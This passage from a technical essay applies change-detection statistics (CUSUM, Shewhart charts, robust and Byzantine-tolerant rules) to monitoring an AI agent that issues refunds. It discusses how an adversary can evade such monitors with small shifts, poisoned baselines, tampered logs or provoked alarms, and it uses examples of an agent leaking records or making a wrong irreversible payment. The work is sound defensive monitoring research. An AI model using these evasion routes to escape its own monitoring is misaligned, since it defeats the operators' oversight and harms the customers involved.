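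| Shift | Threshold | Delay at an ARL of 10,000 | Lorden's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 605 | 1,800 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 | 3,600 | 46,000 |

For the smallest shift, Lorden's formula gives a delay more than four times as long as the ARL, which is impossible because chance alone would set off an alarm sooner. The true delay is over a third of the ARL, so alarms come less than three times as fast after the change as before it, and an alarm gives the operator only weak evidence of a change.

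The operator can shorten the delay by making her measurement less noisy, because $s$ is the size of the shift relative to the noise in her stream. If this turns a shift of 0.02 into one of 0.1, the delay falls from 3,600 observations to 605. A better detector would not help, because CUSUM already has the shortest possible worst-case delay for each shift and ARL, and the table assumes that she knows the size of the shift.

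### How much harm a small shift can do

Small shifts take longer to detect, but whether those delays matter depends on how fast harm grows with the size of the shift. The next table multiplies the delays above by three kinds of harm per observation. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Harm per observation | Shift of 1 | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
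| Proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $s^2/2$ | 7.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Proportional to the shift, $s$ | 15 | 61 | 73 |
| The same for every shift | 15 | 605 | 3,600 |

The reassuring conclusion holds in the first row, where harm grows with the statistical distance between the two distributions. This might be the case when customers tolerate small errors but not large ones. The last row might describe an agent that leaks one confidential record per call, no matter how little its measurements change.

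Monetary losses usually belong in the middle row. If an adversary inflates refunds, the loss per refund is proportional to the shift in the average. By the formulas above, the total loss before the alarm can reach at most about $0.77\sqrt{\text{ARL}}$ standard deviations. If refund amounts vary with a standard deviation of $40, an ARL of 10,000 refunds limits the expected loss to about $3,100, provided the CUSUM is tuned to the shift. Ramtin and colleagues also cover the cases between the rows. If harm per observation is proportional to the divergence raised to a power $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the worst-case total harm grows like $\text{ARL}^{1-\rho}$.

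A long ARL is therefore more expensive when an adversary chooses the shift. In the earlier example, where each false alarm cost $500, the cheapest ARL was 125,000. If every change is an attack of the most damaging size, with losses proportional to the shift, the cheapest ARL is about 7,500. Staying at 125,000 would cost about $5,500 per 10,000 steps instead of $2,000.

### Harm that takes a single step

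None of this helps when one irreversible action does the damage. An agent might handle a thousand refunds correctly and then send one large payment to the wrong account, in which case the damage is done before the second observation after the change.

Average delay is the wrong measure for changes that end quickly. *Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) suggests instead maximising the probability of an alarm within a set number of observations, assuming the change starts at the least favourable time. *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection* (2026) shows that when the alarm must come at the first changed observation, the best rule is a Shewhart test, which uses only the latest value. For longer windows, the paper gives worst-case guarantees but does not claim that its rule is exactly optimal.

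Suppose a single observation jumps by five standard deviations. A one-sided Shewhart chart with an ARL of 10,000 has its limit at 3.72 standard deviations and detects the jump 90% of the time. A CUSUM with the same ARL and an allowance of 0.5 has a threshold of about 7.35 and, starting from zero, detects the jump 0.2% of the time.

Even the Shewhart chart raises an alarm only after the payment has gone out, and only if the measurement looks unusual. The operator therefore has to check each high-stakes action before it takes effect. A deterministic check can compare the amount with the order and the account with the customer's record. More high-stakes actions mean more checks and more wrongful blocks. If the agent issues 20 large refunds a day and the check wrongly blocks 1% of them, one honest customer has to wait for staff every five days on average. Asking a person to approve each action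 is weaker, as the tests of Claude Code's permission prompts showed.

Checks also reduce what the detector has to do. If every refund above $200 gets a check, no unchecked refund can lose more than $200. The CUSUM then only has to limit how long such losses continue, which it does well.

### Designing for the least favourable change

Designing the chart for the smallest shift worth catching, as recommended earlier, is a simple case of *minimax robust* detection, which minimises the maximum delay over a class of changes. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) gives conditions under which this design is exactly optimal.

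The class must contain a *least favourable pair*, one baseline and one changed distribution. The operator scores observations with the pair's likelihood ratio. Scores must tend to be at least as high under the pair's baseline as under any other permitted baseline, and at least as low under its changed distribution as under any other permitted change. Under some technical conditions, an ordinary CUSUM designed for the pair stays within its false-alarm limit for every permitted baseline, and no other rule that does so has a shorter worst-case delay.

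In one of their examples, the mean of a normal stream may rise by anything from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations, so the least favourable change is a rise of 0.1. The table gives simulated worst-case delays at an ARL of 1,000. The last column is for the generalised likelihood ratio, which estimates the size of the shift from the data.

| True shift | CUSUM that knows the shift | Robust CUSUM | Generalised likelihood ratio |
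|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 243 | 243 | 496 |
| 0.2 | 112 | 117 | 184 |
| 0.4 | 43 | 56 | 57 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 36 | 29 |
| 1.0 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |

The robust chart takes twice as long as necessary to detect a shift of one standard deviation, but it detects the smallest shift in half the time the generalised likelihood ratio takes. Accidental faults come in all sizes, which favours the likelihood ratio. An adversary trying to remain unnoticed is more likely to cause small shifts, for which the robust chart is better.

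An adversary can also vary the shift from one observation to the next. According to *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021), the robust CUSUM is still exactly optimal then, as long as every distribution stays within its class. *Distributionally Robust Quickest Change Detection using Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2023) defines the class by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. That method assumes the operator knows the baseline exactly, and it is optimal only in the limit of rare false alarms.

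The guarantee covers only shifts within the class. An operator who sets the minimum shift at 0.1 has no guarantee for a shift of 0.05, so she should base the minimum on how much loss she can tolerate if a smaller shift continues.

### When some streams may be corrupted

Combining streams speeds up detection when none is corrupted, but it can also give an adversary more influence. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (Bayraktar and Lai, 2013) studies several independent streams that feed one decision, one of which an adversary may control. If the operator sums the evidence from all streams in one CUSUM, the corrupted stream can supply as much apparent evidence as a real change in every stream, and false alarms then come as fast as true detections. With nine streams and a shift of one standard deviation in each, the ARL can fall from 10,000 observations to about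 two.

Bayraktar and Lai proposed two remedies. In the *second-alarm* rule, each stream has its own CUSUM, and the operator acts when two of them have raised an alarm. One corrupted stream can then neither cause an alarm alone nor prevent one by staying silent. The other remedy divides the streams into three groups with one CUSUM each and waits for two groups to raise an alarm. Their formulas give roughly these delays for nine streams and an ARL of 10,000:

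| Rule | Delay |
|---|---|
| One CUSUM on the eight honest streams, if the operator knew which they were | 2.4 |
| Two of three groups | at most 12 |
| Two of nine streams | at most 38 |

These are upper limits, and both rules were faster in the researchers' own calculations.

In *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016) later found a rule that is faster in most cases. If at most $M$ streams may be corrupted, the operator ignores the $M$ largest CUSUM values and adds up the rest. When false alarms are rare, the delay is about the same as if $M$ of the honest streams that changed were missing. With $M = 1$, this lengthens the delay slightly if eight honest streams changed and doubles it if only two did. If only one changed, the rule puts no useful limit on the delay. When there are three streams and one may be corrupted, the second-alarm rule is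 better.

These guarantees require that the uncorrupted streams be independent of one another and that the number of corrupted streams have a known upper limit of less than half the total. Ten measurements from one agent's log don't qualify, because anyone who can alter the log can alter all ten. The refund operator could instead combine the agent's log, the payment provider's ledger and customer complaints. But if the log is corrupted and triggers no alarm, the second alarm has to come from the complaints, which may take weeks to arrive.

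### Protecting the record of normal behaviour

A trustworthy stream is little use if the adversary has altered the baseline. Suppose 35 of the 3,500 calls (1%) in the refund operator's calibration set are false records of failures. The estimated failure rate rises from 2% to almost 3%, so the chart will treat the fault she wants to catch as normal.

Taking medians or discarding extreme values, the usual ways to handle bad data, doesn't help here because a false failure looks like any other failure. Such methods are limited even for measurements with visible outliers. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies streams in which up to a share $\varepsilon$ of the data may follow any distribution. If the operator knows only an upper bound on the standard deviation of the good data, no detector can reliably find shifts smaller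 than $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ times that bound. The multiplier is 0.07 with 1% contamination and 0.16 with 5%. For smaller shifts, any detector with a lifetime false-alarm cap of 5% has, in at least one case, a 95% or greater chance of never raising an alarm.

A change can also come too early to detect reliably. Tang and colleagues consider an operator who must learn the baseline from the stream itself. With $n$ normal observations before the change, she can't count on detecting a shift much smaller than $1/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations, even if all the data are clean. An adversary who is present almost from the start leaves her with very few normal observations for comparison.

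Their detector compares robust averages of early and recent data and comes close to these limits, but the operator has to specify the level of contamination, which she can only guess. Keeping bad records out is safer. She can collect the calibration set from test requests that outsiders can't influence, and store it where neither the agent nor its suppliers can change it. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, a protected baseline goes out of date as the agent legitimately changes, and each replacement needs the same checks.

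### Alarms that someone provokes

The ARL limits only false alarms that occur by chance. Someone who can influence the stream may be able to cause alarms whenever they like, for example by sending a burst of requests that are bound to fail. At the earlier prices, one provoked alarm a day for a month would cost $15,000 in investigations. If each alarm halted the agent, it would cost $60,000, and the adversary would in effect control when customers get refunds. The alarms can also make a later, real attack harder to detect, because reviewers start dismissing alarms or the operator raises the threshold to stop them.

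Responding to each alarm first with the test requests described earlier would cut the cost of a month of daily alarms from $15,000 to $900. The tests work here because the adversary's requests don't change how an unaltered agent answers the test requests. Operators should halt the agent only when failed tests or a second independent stream confirms the alarm.

The operator can also limit how much any one observation adds to the sum. Unnikrishnan and colleagues derived such a limit from their robust design for the case where a small share of the data may be arbitrary. The least favourable pair gives ordinary log-likelihood scores, capped at both ends. For a shift of one standard deviation and 5% arbitrary data, the caps are about −0.95 and +0.95. At a threshold of log 1,000 = 6.9, an alarm then takes at least eight observations, whereas without caps a single value 7.4 standard deviations above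 the mean would be enough.

In their simulations with an ARL of 1,000, this protection raised the average delay from 9.1 observations to 15.1. Protection against 0.5% of the data being arbitrary raised the delay only from 10.4 to 11.3.

That design treats the bad observations as independent of earlier data, but an adversary can react to what has already happened. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) rescales the capped scores so that they remain a fair bet even against an adversary who reacts. An operator who starts a new bet at every step, as an e-detector does, is guaranteed a minimum ARL. The share of bad data must be less than half the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The limit is about 19% for a shift of one standard deviation and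 2% for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations.

An adversary who sends hundreds of requests in a row exceeds any such share, so the operator can also cap how much one customer's requests add to the sum in a day. The cap will make her chart slower to detect a real fault that affects only one large customer, so that customer may need a separate chart.
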